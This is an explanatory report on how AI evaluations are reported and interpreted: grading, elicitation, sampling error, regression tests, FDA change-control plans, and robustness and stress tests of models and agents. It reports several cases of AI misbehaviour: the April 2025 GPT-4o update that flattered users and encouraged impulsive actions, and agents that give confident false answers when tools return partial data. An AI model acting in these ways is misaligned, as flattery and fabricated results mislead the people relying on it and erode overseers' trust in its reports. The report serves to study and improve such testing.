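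A strict answer key may fail a correct answer for using different units, while a loose one may give credit for plausible but empty answers. An AI grader may also favor answers from models of its own family. STREAM therefore requires developers to report whether they checked an automatic grader against human graders or another automatic grader. For full credit, they must also report how well the two agreed. In a test of dangerous abilities, the most worrying error is grading too harshly, because it makes the model look safer than it is.

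#### Elicitation

A developer must report the exact model version it tested, which safeguards were on, and the methods it used to get the model's best performance. Without these details, a low score could mean that the model lacks the ability, that it refused to answer, or that the testers made little effort to bring out the ability.

Refusals alone could change the verdict in the running example. Suppose that 30 of the model's 80 failures were refusals. It then got 120 of the 170 questions it attempted right, or 71%, which is above the threshold. An attacker who found a way around the refusals might get similar performance. McCaslin and colleagues recommend testing the model both with and without safeguards, since testing only the version without them can also mislead. They point to an OpenAI model card in which the version with safeguards did better on two chemical and biological tests,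 perhaps because the tuning that removed the refusals had also damaged the model.

Developers should describe their methods in detail because methods greatly affect benchmark scores. McCaslin and colleagues cite work by Davidson and others from 2023, which found that techniques such as tool training and scaffolding could each raise a model's benchmark results enough to rival those of much larger models. Readers can learn almost nothing from a phrase like "custom fine-tuning" about whether the developer used such techniques well.

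Testers can also adjust their prompts too closely to particular questions, so that the final score partly measures how well the prompts fit those questions. The International Network calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It advises testers to set aside a few items for exploring, use 70–80% for tuning the set-up, and keep the remaining 20–30% unseen until the final run. On a small benchmark, this leaves few questions for the final run, which makes the score less precise.

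#### Performance and sampling error

STREAM requires summary statistics, a measure of uncertainty, and results under other test conditions or a statement that the developer didn't try any. The average describes typical behavior, but the maximum can matter more for dangerous abilities because an attacker may need only one good answer.

The questions in a benchmark are a sample of the questions someone could have written. A different 200 would have given a somewhat different score. If the items are independent and resemble a random sample, the standard error of a proportion measures how much the score would typically vary:

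SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

Here p is the share correct and n is the number of items. For 120 correct answers out of 200, p is 0.60, and the standard error is √(0.60 × 0.40 / 200) = 0.035, or about 3.5 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score, from about 53% to 67%.

The developer's threshold of 65% falls inside that interval, so this test does not rule out that the model has reached it. A developer that reported only "60%, below our threshold of 65%" would claim more than the test showed. With the same score on about 370 questions, the interval would just exclude 65%. Halving the width of an interval takes four times as many questions.

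Holding back questions makes the final score less precise. If the testers use 150 of the 200 items for tuning and keep 50 for the final run, a score of 60% has an interval of roughly 46% to 74%. The International Network describes its percentages as a rule of thumb. A tester with few items has to accept either a biased score or an imprecise one, or write more questions.

Comparisons between models need the same care. Canada's industry department, in ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, gives the example of one model that scores 83 out of 100 and another that scores 87. The first score alone has an interval of 74% to 89%, so there may be no statistical reason to think the second model better. (The simple formula gives 76% to 90%. ISED's figures match a refinement, the Wilson interval, which works better for scores near 0 or 100%.)

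Checking whether two intervals overlap is only a rough method, since both models answered the same questions. Only the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong help show which is better. If the second model leads by four, it might have won 14 of those questions and lost 10, which is very weak evidence, or won four and lost none. Even four to none isn't conclusive, because four tosses of a fair coin all land the same way one time in eight.

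A narrow interval can also leave out the uncertainty that comes from the choice of questions. A developer could run the same 200 items fifty times and publish a tiny margin of error, but this would only show how steady the model is on those 200 items. STREAM requires some measure of uncertainty and, for full credit, the number of runs, but it lets the developer choose the measure, so readers should check whether the interval accounts for the choice of questions. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) addresses this problem in its report AI 800-3, using a statistical model that also estimates how hard each question is. NIST tested this method on 22 leading language models and three benchmarks, and found that in many cases it measured uncertainty more precisely than current techniques.

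#### Baselines

The EU Code asks for human baselines where applicable. STREAM says developers must disclose how many people took the test, their qualifications, their scores, how much time they had and what resources they could use. For full credit, developers must also disclose how they recruited and motivated the participants. Qualifications matter because an expert in one field may lack knowledge of another; a virologist, for example, may do poorly on questions about delivering a weapon. Motivation matters because tired or unpaid experts score low, which makes the model look more dangerous than it is.

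Human scores have sampling error too. In McCaslin and colleagues' invented example, 15 experts average 62%, with an interval of about 52% to 72%. Nobody could say whether a model that scored 60% was better or worse than such experts.

A developer that did not test people must explain why and offer another comparison, such as a more capable model already in use. This is reasonable for a small company, but it risks what McCaslin and colleagues call ratcheting. If each developer shows only that its model is no worse than the last one, the field can gradually pass a dangerous level without any single report looking alarming.

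#### Interpretation

The final group connects the scores to a decision. The developer states its conclusion about the model's risk, the evidence that would have changed that conclusion, and whether it registered this in advance. It also gives a forecast of near-term performance, how long its staff had to consider the results before release, and any notable disagreements among the staff.

Without these details, a system card may list forty scores and a reassuring verdict without explaining how one supports the other. The forecast of later scores matters because users often find better ways to elicit a model's abilities after release, so the model may soon exceed its release-day score. The time staff had to consider the results matters because they have sometimes had only hours or days, which is too little to notice that 30 of the failures were refusals.

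### When the test itself is the problem

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) explains that when the company calls a model "safer than its predecessor", it means the model scored better on a set of tests somebody built. A fully reported score can still mislead if the test is flawed.

Benchmark questions and answers may end up in a model's training data, because developers train on vast amounts of text from the internet. A model that has seen them can score well from memory and then fail on new questions. Some benchmark writers insert a "canary string", a distinctive piece of text that lets developers find and exclude the file, but ISED doubts that anyone can reliably keep public material out of training. It recommends keeping some questions private. If a model gets 85% on the public questions and 70% on equally hard private ones, a leak is the most likely explanation. ISED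 adds that holding back only a few questions won't help much, because developers can generate near-copies of the released ones and train on those.

Whether a leak helps the developer's case depends on the claim. If the developer is selling the model as a good medical assistant, a leak makes the model look better than it is. In a dangerous-capability test, a leak makes the model look more dangerous, which doesn't help a developer that wants to show its model is harmless. A low score on a leaked test is, if anything, stronger evidence that the model lacks the ability.

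Developers can inflate a score without any leak. McCaslin and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Singh and others, which found that companies tested several variants of a model in ways that fitted them to particular benchmarks. Picking the best of many variants has a similar effect, and a report that gives only that variant's score hides the selection. If ten variants are equally good, each score has a standard error of 3.5 points and the errors are independent, the best score will be about five points above the variants' true ability on average. The gap is smaller in practice because similar variants tend to fail on the same questions.

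One remedy is for someone other than the developer to keep the test questions secret. In July 2026, NIST launched a program that grades models on data they have not seen (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). It starts with models that handle both images and text (PYMNTS, *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*). Such programs must also control how they run the models, because sending the questions to a developer's own servers reveals them to the developer.

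A test has **construct validity** if it measures what its name says. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review by 29 experts of 445 language-model benchmarks, found recurring problems in how benchmark designers define what they are measuring, choose tasks and score answers. Its first recommendations are to define the phenomenon and then measure only that, which is harder than it sounds. ISED gives the example of a general-knowledge test that includes the question "Who is the current Prime Minister of Canada?" The answer changes over time, so a model may get it wrong only because its training data ended before an election. The question therefore partly tests how recent the data is, though a designer may have good reasons to include it.

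The International Network warns that automating grading pushes designers towards testing what a machine can score easily, which may not be what they care about. For example, a multiple-choice test of laboratory troubleshooting is easy to mark, but it leaves out skills such as noticing that a culture smells wrong.

A benchmark is **saturated** when its scores no longer separate the best models, which can happen well below 100%. A 2025 study by Justen, quoted by McCaslin and colleagues, found that models had levelled off far below full marks on several biology benchmarks, which suggested both saturation and errors in the benchmarks' data. If 8% of the answers in the key are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly will score about 92%, and a model that scores 95% has probably learned some of the wrong answers.

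An easy test can rule out a dangerous ability only if the model fails it. Once the test is saturated, meaning that every new model passes, it can no longer support a case for release, and the developer needs a harder test.

### NIST and the international institutes

NIST's draft AI 800-2, published in January 2026, covers automated benchmark evaluations of language models in general. It applies to more kinds of benchmark than STREAM and gives more detail on running the tests. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft is voluntary and mainly for technical staff at organisations that build, buy or test AI. Its three parts cover setting objectives and choosing benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. STREAM is mostly for people writing or reading the finished report. A laboratory that had followed AI 800-2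 would probably already have much of the information needed for a report that follows STREAM.

Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) refers NIST to its researchers' work on the reliability of AI agents. Average accuracy can hide differences in reliability. If two agents both score 90%, but one always fails the same tenth of its tasks while the other fails unpredictably, a business could plan around the first much more easily. NIST has since extended its guidance to uplift trials in a separate draft, which it announced in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

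The International Network, whose ten members include the United States, the EU and Japan, based its advice for outside evaluators on AI 800-2. It finished the document around the time of a meeting in Seoul in July 2026, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The advice is most detailed on elicitation and finding faults. For example, it recommends reading transcripts of failed runs and investigating when a model's score differs greatly from the developer's published figure. It does not cover how to interpret results, for which STREAM has five criteria.

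ISED's post is part of a series by members of the same network, and is the closest of these to STREAM because it covers what to disclose. Its list of minimum requirements is shorter than STREAM's: the purpose of the test and the setting it applies to, the method, the exact system and its settings, the limits and uncertainty, and any conflicts of interest. It does not require evaluators to report predictions or say which results would have changed their minds. But it applies to any evaluation, and it covers conflicts of interest more directly than STREAM, which includes only some relevant details, such as the affiliations of the people who wrote and marked the questions.

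ISED and STREAM largely agree about secrecy. ISED distinguishes between what evaluators should tell the public, trusted bodies such as governments, and the developer, who may need every detail of a weakness to fix it. STREAM lets a developer omit hazardous details without losing marks if it gives them to an independent party and that party vouches for them in the report. This is better than redaction alone because someone outside the company has reviewed the omitted details.

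### The cost of a checklist

McCaslin and colleagues anticipated complaints that a 28-item checklist would burden people already working to a release date and would mostly produce careful box-ticking.

To the objection that reporting takes too much work, STREAM replies that it mainly requires developers to write down what they already did. In its own sample answers, many criteria took only a few sentences. It also supplies a three-page template, which it suggests might save time. A NIST draft on AI documentation offers some support, reporting strong indications from many stakeholders, most notably companies, that a standard format would reduce the time and effort of writing and reading documents. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025), which proposes its own format, likewise argues that reports should be easy to write and should not force developers to run expensive extra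 tests.

The reply is convincing for most of the list. Stating the number of questions, for example, costs nothing. Human baselines are the main exception. Paying the 15 experts in the invented example $200 an hour for up to eight hours each would cost as much as $24,000 before bonuses. A leading AI company could easily afford that, but it is a lot for a university group. STREAM does accept cost as a reason for not having a baseline.

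To reduce box-ticking, McCaslin and colleagues say they removed items whose value to readers was unclear and replaced vague questions with specific ones. A question like "Does it describe how the test was developed?" tends to draw filler, whereas an answer about the item writers' qualifications can be checked. They also had five people use a near-final version of the standard to grade two published reports, and rewrote parts of it in response to their feedback.

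This deals with vagueness, but a developer that never checked its automatic grader can still get full credit on that criterion by briefly explaining why, as can one that tried no alternative test conditions. The rule makes sense in a reporting standard, because the reader learns that the check is missing. But it also means that two reports with the same total can describe very different amounts of work, so a regulator or buyer who uses STREAM should read the answers and ignore the total. ISED makes the related point that overly rigid formats risk encouraging gaming.

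## Regression tests between versions of a system

A new version of an AI system can score higher than the old one and still fail at tasks the old one did correctly. Developers mostly advertise the higher score. But a hospital that has used a triage assistant for a year has built its routines around what the assistant does well, so it also needs to know what no longer works.

A **negative flip** is an item that the old version got right and the new version gets wrong. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) gives an example. When asked for the loudest animal on Earth, Qwen 2.5 correctly chose the blue whale, but Qwen 3 chose the howler monkey, even though Qwen 3 was about four points more accurate on average.

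### Counting what broke

Suppose a developer tests two versions of a triage assistant on the same 1,000 cases:

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 750 | 50 |
| Old version wrong | 70 | 130 |

Accuracy rises from 80% to 82% because the new version corrects 70 of the old version's errors and makes 50 new ones. The new errors affect 5% of all cases, and they may matter more than the corrections. If the 70 corrections are patients with sprained ankles whom the old version sent to the emergency department, and the 50 new errors are patients with heart attacks whom the new version tells to wait, the hospital should refuse the update.

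The negative flip rate has two definitions. The original definition, in *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020), divides the losses by all items, which gives 5% here. Sheng and Lu divide by the items the old version got right, which gives 50/800, or 6.25%. The difference is much larger when the old version was weak. If it had got only 200 items right, 50 losses would be 5% on the first definition and 25% on the second.

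The first definition also favors accurate models. A version that fails on 3% of items can't have a flip rate above 3%, even if every failure is new. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) therefore proposes the "negative flip impact", the share of the new version's errors that are negative flips. In the example it is 50/180, or 28%. Readers can calculate all of these figures if the developer publishes the four counts in the table.

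### Whether the gain is real

The same counts show whether the two-point gain could be luck. As in any comparison on shared questions, only the cases on which the versions disagree count, and here there are 120 of them. The statistician Quinn McNemar built a test on this idea in 1947:

(gains − losses)² / (gains + losses) = (70 − 50)² / (70 + 50) = 3.33

If the two versions were equally accurate, this statistic would exceed 3.84 only about 5% of the time. Here it is 3.33, so the gain is not significant at the 5% level (p is about 0.07). With 25 gains and 5 losses, the average would also rise by two points, but the statistic would be 13.3, which is strong evidence of improvement.

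This test is two-sided, so it looks for a change in either direction. A developer that tested only for improvement would roughly halve the p-value and could report a significant gain from the same data. A one-sided test is legitimate if the developer chose it beforehand, so the developer should report when it made that choice.

Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, use a one-sided paired test to check whether changes that make a model cheaper to run, such as storing its numbers less precisely, also make it worse. One such change lowered a small Llama model's accuracy by 0.79%. When they treated the two scores as independent, the drop was hard to distinguish from sampling error. Under the paired test, the probability of a result at least that bad would be below 1 in 50,000 if the change had no real effect on accuracy.

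A test that finds no significant regression may have been too small to detect one. Suppose a new version fails six of 100 cases that the old version passed, and passes two that the old version failed. McNemar's statistic is only 2, so the developer can truthfully report "no statistically significant regression". But accuracy fell by four points, and the data are compatible with a true fall of about nine points.

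### How much an average can hide

Some flips are noise. Kübler and colleagues point out that the same model can answer differently depending on the hardware, the software and which other requests the computer is processing at the same time. Some of the 50 losses in the example might therefore have appeared if the developer had compared two runs of the old version.

Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, asked each model the same 2,000 multiple-choice questions ten times. He counted a question as reliably changed only if the shift in accuracy was larger than variation between runs would explain. From Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3, average accuracy rose by 2.8 points, with accuracy reliably improving on 306 questions and reliably falling on 254.

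Part of this pattern is automatic, because a model's accuracy can only fall on questions it always answered correctly. That effect should be similar in every subject, but the losses differed by subject. Qwen got worse at law, so a law firm that upgraded it because of the average score would have made a mistake. An update of Llama that gained 1.6 points overall got worse at physics.

Cacioli also found that comparing a single run of each Llama version would have missed 42% of the questions whose results had reliably changed, and that a quarter of the changes it flagged would have been noise. He estimates that three runs per question would give good reliability, which is affordable for most benchmarks. All these models had only 7 to 8 billion parameters, so the size of the effect may differ in the largest current models.

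Users would benefit from knowing in advance which answers an update is likely to break. Sheng and Lu looked for warning signs, such as the new model's low confidence in an answer, across six updates and six benchmarks, but no single sign worked in all of them. They also tried sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model. This produced a clear net gain in only one of the three cases they highlight, because the old model also fails on questions the new one can now answer.

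Changing one component can also cause flips, even if the model stays the same. *RAGFlip* (2026) examines systems that search documents and pass what they find to a model. A newer search method sometimes missed a relevant passage that the older one had found. Only 15–21% of these misses turned a right answer into a wrong one. The share was low mostly because the model had already been getting the questions wrong. A developer that reports only search flips would therefore overstate the damage, so it should also test the final answers.

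### Updates that passed their tests

These methods can find a regression only if the test covers the kind of behavior that broke. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

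OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company came to release the update. Its automated tests generally looked good. In an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small share of users and compares their reactions, people seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy to check this impression, and it released the update based on the favorable results.

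The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night as a stopgap. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

The A/B test was weaker evidence than it looked because OpenAI's A/B tests use the same kind of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that it had added to the training of this update. OpenAI believes the added ratings helped make the model more agreeable. A model trained to please users will do well in a test of whether it pleases them, so the test was unlikely to show that the model had become too agreeable.

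OpenAI promised to treat behavior problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the only evidence is testers' impressions, and to publish known limitations with its smaller updates. The first promise is more important because a tester's vague discomfort, though poor evidence that a model is dangerous, is a good reason to delay a release for a few days and build a proper test.

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, from September 2025, describes regressions caused by faults in the systems running Claude rather than by a new model. Three faults made Claude's answers worse in August and early September. One sent some requests to servers set up for much longer texts. It initially affected 0.8% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model, but a routine change in how Anthropic distributed requests among servers raised this to 16% in the worst hour. Another fault occasionally put Thai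 or Chinese characters into answers to English questions.

Anthropic's benchmarks missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Another reason is that a fault affecting 0.8% of requests can lower a benchmark score by at most about 0.8 points, which is within the sampling error of a 1,000-item test. Anthropic said it would build more sensitive tests and run them continuously on the systems its customers use.

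It had similar trouble in 2026 with Claude Code, its programming tool. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces users' complaints to three changes:

- In March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning to make the tool faster. Its tests had shown slightly worse results, which it considered a fair price. Users disagreed, and it reversed the change in April.
- Later in March, a bug made the tool repeatedly discard its earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour. The bug got past code reviews, automated tests and staff use.
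- In April, Anthropic told the model to keep its answers short. Weeks of testing had found no regression, but a broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction after four days.

The test worked only in the first case, where it measured a real loss, but Anthropic misjudged how much users would mind. None of the three changes altered the underlying model, so a law that requires a new report only for a substantially modified model would probably not cover them.

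### When the tested version is not the released one

A checkpoint is a copy of a model saved during its training. Thorough testing can take weeks, and developers often keep training in the meantime. A system card may therefore give results from an earlier checkpoint under the name of the released model. Readers will assume that the numbers describe the product they can use.

OpenAI acknowledged this problem in its GPT-4 system card. The Alignment Research Center had run its self-replication tests on earlier versions of the model, and OpenAI wrote that the Center would need to test the final version before anyone could reach a reliable judgment.

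Even if a little extra training barely changes the average score, hundreds of individual answers can change. Small changes that seem harmless separately may also do harm in combination. OpenAI had tested several adjustments in its GPT-4o update separately, and each looked beneficial, but it believes that together they may have caused the model's sycophancy.

If an earlier checkpoint could already do something dangerous, that is still a good reason for concern about the released model. A checkpoint's inability to do it is much weaker evidence that the released model is harmless, because later training may have added the ability.

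The same mismatch can affect informal testing. Anthropic's staff often used a different build of Claude Code from the public one, and the company now wants more of them to use the exact public build. The best remedy is for the developer to rerun its tests on the final version. If there isn't time to rerun them all, it can rerun a random sample, publish which results changed, and mark every result that comes from an earlier version.

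### How the FDA fixes the tests in advance

Regression results can have consequences under US medical regulation. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally has to review changes that could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness. For devices that use AI, it also accepts a **predetermined change control plan**, which lets the manufacturer make certain updates without a new application each time. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) says a plan should describe the planned changes, the methods for developing, testing and introducing them, and their likely effects.

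Under the FDA's December 2024 guidance, the manufacturer sets the measures, statistical tests and acceptance criteria before it makes an update. If the update fails and the manufacturer can't resolve the failure, it must record the failure and not release the update. The guidance is not binding, but a manufacturer that departs from its authorized plan will probably need a new application.

The manufacturer should compare each update with both the previous version and the original. Otherwise, five updates that each lower the device's score by one point could all look acceptable, even though together they lower it by five.

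One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is software that warns hospital staff when a patient is becoming unstable. The manufacturer wants fewer false alarms, but sensitivity, the share of real emergencies the software catches, must stay within a set margin of the original's. The FDA leaves the numbers blank, but if the original's sensitivity were 90% and the margin were two percentage points, the manufacturer would have to show with statistical confidence that the new version caught more than 88% of emergencies.

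Statisticians call this a non-inferiority test, and it puts the burden of proof on the manufacturer. A small sample helps the developer in an ordinary regression test, because it makes a real loss harder to detect, but it hurts the developer in a non-inferiority test, because it makes a loss larger than the margin harder to rule out. The 100-case test described earlier would fail because it could not exclude a nine-point fall.

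The FDA also asks how the manufacturer will avoid learning too much about test data it reuses. This risk is particularly high for regression tests, because developers run the same items on every version and can end up tuning the system to pass them.

Fixed tests would not have caught GPT-4o's sycophancy, because nobody had written one for it. The FDA's approach partly allows for such gaps by not relying only on tests set in advance. According to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025), the August 2025 edition of the FDA's guidance calls for plans to monitor performance in real use, including when to return to an earlier version.

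The FDA's approach would be hard to apply to a general-purpose chatbot. The FDA wants a limited number of specific changes to a device with a defined use, but a chatbot has thousands of uses, and an update may affect any of them. A company selling a triage assistant built on a general-purpose model could still adopt most of the approach, and a hospital could write the acceptance criteria into its contract.

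### What a regression report should contain

A useful regression report would include:

- the exact old and new versions, with their standing instructions, default settings, tools and other components, and whether the new one is the version on release;
- the four counts of cases that both versions got right, both got wrong, the new one gained and the new one lost;
- the number of runs per item, and how many answers flip when the old version runs twice;
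- a paired test or confidence interval, with the largest acceptable loss and the date the developer chose it;
- the losses by subject and severity, with a few examples;
- a comparison with an older baseline as well as the previous version;
- any concerns from testers that the scores did not capture, and what the developer did about them;
- the conditions under which the developer would restore the old version.

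Most of this takes little extra work, because a developer that compares two versions has usually run both on the same items. Repeated runs take more work, but the developer can limit them to the most important cases. The four counts also don't reveal any test questions, so a developer can publish them even for a test it must keep private.

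## Robustness and stress tests

Robustness and stress tests keep the system the same and change the questions or the conditions it works in, whereas regression tests use the same questions on a changed system.

Robustness tests stay within normal use and stress tests go beyond it, so their results mean different things. If a triage assistant gets 85% of misspelled cases right, a hospital can expect similar accuracy when its own nurses make typing errors. If the assistant gets 40% right when half of every record is missing, that figure shows what could happen when the records system fails, but it doesn't predict performance on an ordinary day. Researchers often call both kinds "stress tests", so readers have to look at the conditions to judge which kind was run.

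Testers usually reword or corrupt the input, use data from a place or period that the developer didn't train on, or remove information that the task needs. With an agent, which carries out a task in several steps using tools such as databases, they can also overload the tools or make them fail. Deliberate attacks differ from these tests because an attacker searches for an input that makes the system fail.

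### Equal scores, different models

An ordinary test usually draws its questions from the same source as the training data. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) showed that a good score on such a test can mislead when the training process is **underspecified**, meaning that it can produce many models that do equally well on the test but behave differently elsewhere.

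One of their illustrations is an epidemic forecast. Early in an epidemic, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β measures how fast the disease spreads and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. Early case counts show only this growth rate, so they can't distinguish a disease with β = 0.3 and D = 10 from one with β = 1.2 and D = 1, since both grow at 0.2 per day. But in the standard epidemic model, about 30% of the population is infected at the peak of the first epidemic, compared with about 1.5% at the peak of the second.

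D'Amour and colleagues found the same problem in image recognition. They trained 50 copies of a standard classifier, changing only the random seed, which determines arbitrary choices such as the model's starting values. The copies averaged 75.9% on the ordinary test, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's score on the ordinary images did not reliably predict its score on the pixelated ones.

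They also trained ten versions of a model that detects diabetic eye disease and tested them on photographs from a type of camera missing from the training data. The versions differed more on these photographs than on the standard test, and the smaller number of photographs did not easily explain why.

A score on an ordinary test therefore can't show that a system is ready for conditions the test leaves out. A stress-test result also applies only to the trained model tested, so a developer that retrains the model, even with the same data and method, should run the stress tests again. These classifiers are old and small by today's standards, but a larger one in the same study had the same problem.

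### A sepsis alarm in other hospitals

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Epic Systems, which sells medical-record software, built a model that scores each hospital patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

The usual accuracy measure for such a model is the AUROC, the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than a randomly chosen patient without sepsis. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1.

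In 2021, Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on 38,455 stays in the university's own hospital system (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*). Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan team measured 0.63. The model missed 67% of the 2,552 sepsis cases, although it raised alerts in 18% of all stays. Only about one alert in eight was for a patient with sepsis.

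The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains much of the gap. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict sepsis that clinicians had recognised, at the time they recognised it. The Michigan team used clinical criteria and left out scores that came too late to help. Singh said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong and that the two groups defined sepsis differently.

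The fall from 0.76–0.83 to 0.63 doesn't measure the effect of moving to a new hospital, because the definition of sepsis changed too. The result was still a serious failure for hospitals, which need a warning before their doctors notice sepsis. One outside test would also not have been enough to establish how well the model works. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside validations of the model produced figures from 0.47, slightly worse than a coin toss, to 0.83.

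Epic released a second version in 2022, whose figures have held up much better. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) followed 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems.

| Sepsis model | Epic's AUROC | Independent AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 0.76–0.83 | 0.63 in the 2021 study; 0.65–0.84 at four health systems in the 2026 study |
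| Version 2 | 0.83–0.86 | 0.82–0.92 at the same four health systems |

A hospital has a lot to check even when a model's AUROC is good. The risk score at which version 2 caught 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold, it would have missed many more cases. The share of alerts that were correct ranged from 13% to 26%. The AUROC also depends on what counts as one prediction. At Michigan, it was 0.82 for whole visits, but 0.75 when the researchers judged every 15-minute score by whether sepsis followed within four hours.

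Buyers could also easily overlook two limits of the results. All four health systems had tuned the model on their own past patients, so the study doesn't show how well it works untuned. Wong and colleagues excluded patients who developed sepsis in the first hour without a blood count, because Epic advises against using scores from that hour until the count is available. These patients made up 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site.

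### Removing the image from a medical question

Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Readiness*, tested whether models that do well on questions about medical images actually use the images. The team, at Microsoft Research, ran six models on multiple-choice questions from two medical journals, the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) and *JAMA*, and then altered the questions in several ways. These are the results for OpenAI's GPT-5:

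| Change | Questions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image removed, *JAMA* | 1,141 | 86.6% | 82.9% |
| Image removed, *NEJM* | 743 | 80.9% | 67.6% |
| Image removed, *NEJM* questions that need it | 175 | 66.3% | 37.7% |
| Answer options reordered, without image | 175 | 37.7% | 32.0% |
| Answer options reordered, with image | 175 | 66.3% | 70.9% |
| Image swapped so that a different option is correct | 40 | 83.3% | 51.7% |

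The third row is the most informative because GPT-5 scored 37.7% without the images on 175 questions that clinicians had agreed nobody could answer without them. Guessing among five options would give 20%, so GPT-5 must have used other clues, such as memorised questions or familiar sets of answers. When the researchers replaced all the wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions, its score without the images fell to 20%.

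The older GPT-4o got only 3.4% right without the image, the lowest score, because it mostly declined to answer. A doctor would want a model to decline when the image is missing, so a test that removes necessary information should count refusals separately from wrong answers.

The evidence on reordering is weaker. Without the image, GPT-5 got 10 fewer of the 175 questions right after reordering, but with the image it got eight more right. Gu and colleagues suggest that chance may explain the gain, in which case it may also explain much of the loss. Swapping the image had a far larger effect, but that test included only 40 questions, and the new images may have been harder to read.

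Gu and colleagues also combine five of their tests into one robustness score, which is hard to interpret. One part lowers the score if a model does worse without the image, so a model that relied on the image as it should would lose points. Another part lowers the score if the model still does well without the image on questions that need it.

The study gives good reason to doubt that a high score on these benchmarks measures skill at reading medical images. The models may still have had some of that skill, since GPT-5 scored 90.9% when it had the image and all the wrong options were irrelevant. Newer models have since replaced all six, and the tests would need to be rerun on them to find out whether they have the same weakness.

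### When an agent's tools fail

Agents depend on tools that sometimes break, and recent studies disagree about how well agents handle these failures. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) tested 15 models on general-assistant and customer-service tasks while injecting faults with a probability of 20%. It measured robustness as accuracy with the faults divided by accuracy without them, capped at 1. Most models scored close to 1. Models differed more from one another when the researchers reworded the instructions, which seems odd, since a reworded request ought to be easier to handle than a broken tool.

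Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) report much worse results in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*. They tested four agents on 30 tasks with nine types of fault, for 2,100 runs in all. The weakest agent reached the right answer in 19% of runs and the strongest in 68%. The paper distinguishes failures in which the agent admitted that the data was unavailable from those in which it confidently gave a false answer, which happened in 6% to 26% of runs.

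The type of fault mattered more than the choice of model. When a tool denied access, the agents admitted failure 78% of the time and gave a false answer 15% of the time. When a tool returned only part of the data as though it were complete, they gave a false answer 38% of the time. In one run, the agent added up half the rows of a table and reported total revenue of $32,000, when the true figure was $48,750. A hospital laboratory feed that drops half its results without warning may therefore be more dangerous than one that stops working.

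The two studies used different models and tasks, so their results aren't directly comparable. But a claim that an agent is "robust to tool failure" means little unless the developer lists the failures it tested.

Developers should also report how intense the faults were. In *AgentCE-Bench* (2026), performance was noticeably worse when testers rejected 10% of tool calls at random, and it fell further at 30%. Testing at several levels shows where the decline begins. Of the infrastructure faults Gupta (2026) tried in *ReliabilityBench*, rate limits, where a service turns away requests because it has received too many, did the most harm. Disrupting the connection to the model itself can cause much larger losses, lowering success by up to 50 percentage points in a benchmark that *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) cites.

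*Beyond Function Calling* (2026) proposes that injected failures should be disruptive but recoverable. This is a sensible rule for measuring how well agents recover, since no agent can recover from a fault that has no workaround. But real faults are sometimes unrecoverable, so tests should also include faults of that kind and measure whether the agent reports that it can't finish.

Current models also show the gap between ordinary scores and robustness that D'Amour and colleagues found in image classifiers. In *AgentPerturb*, Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) took 25 tasks from each of two agent benchmarks and made 12 altered versions of each task. Each version removed information, added irrelevant information or introduced errors in one of four places: the user's request, the written procedures, the earlier context or the tool descriptions. On average, ten models lost 21.8% of their original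 score on one benchmark and 26.4% on the other.

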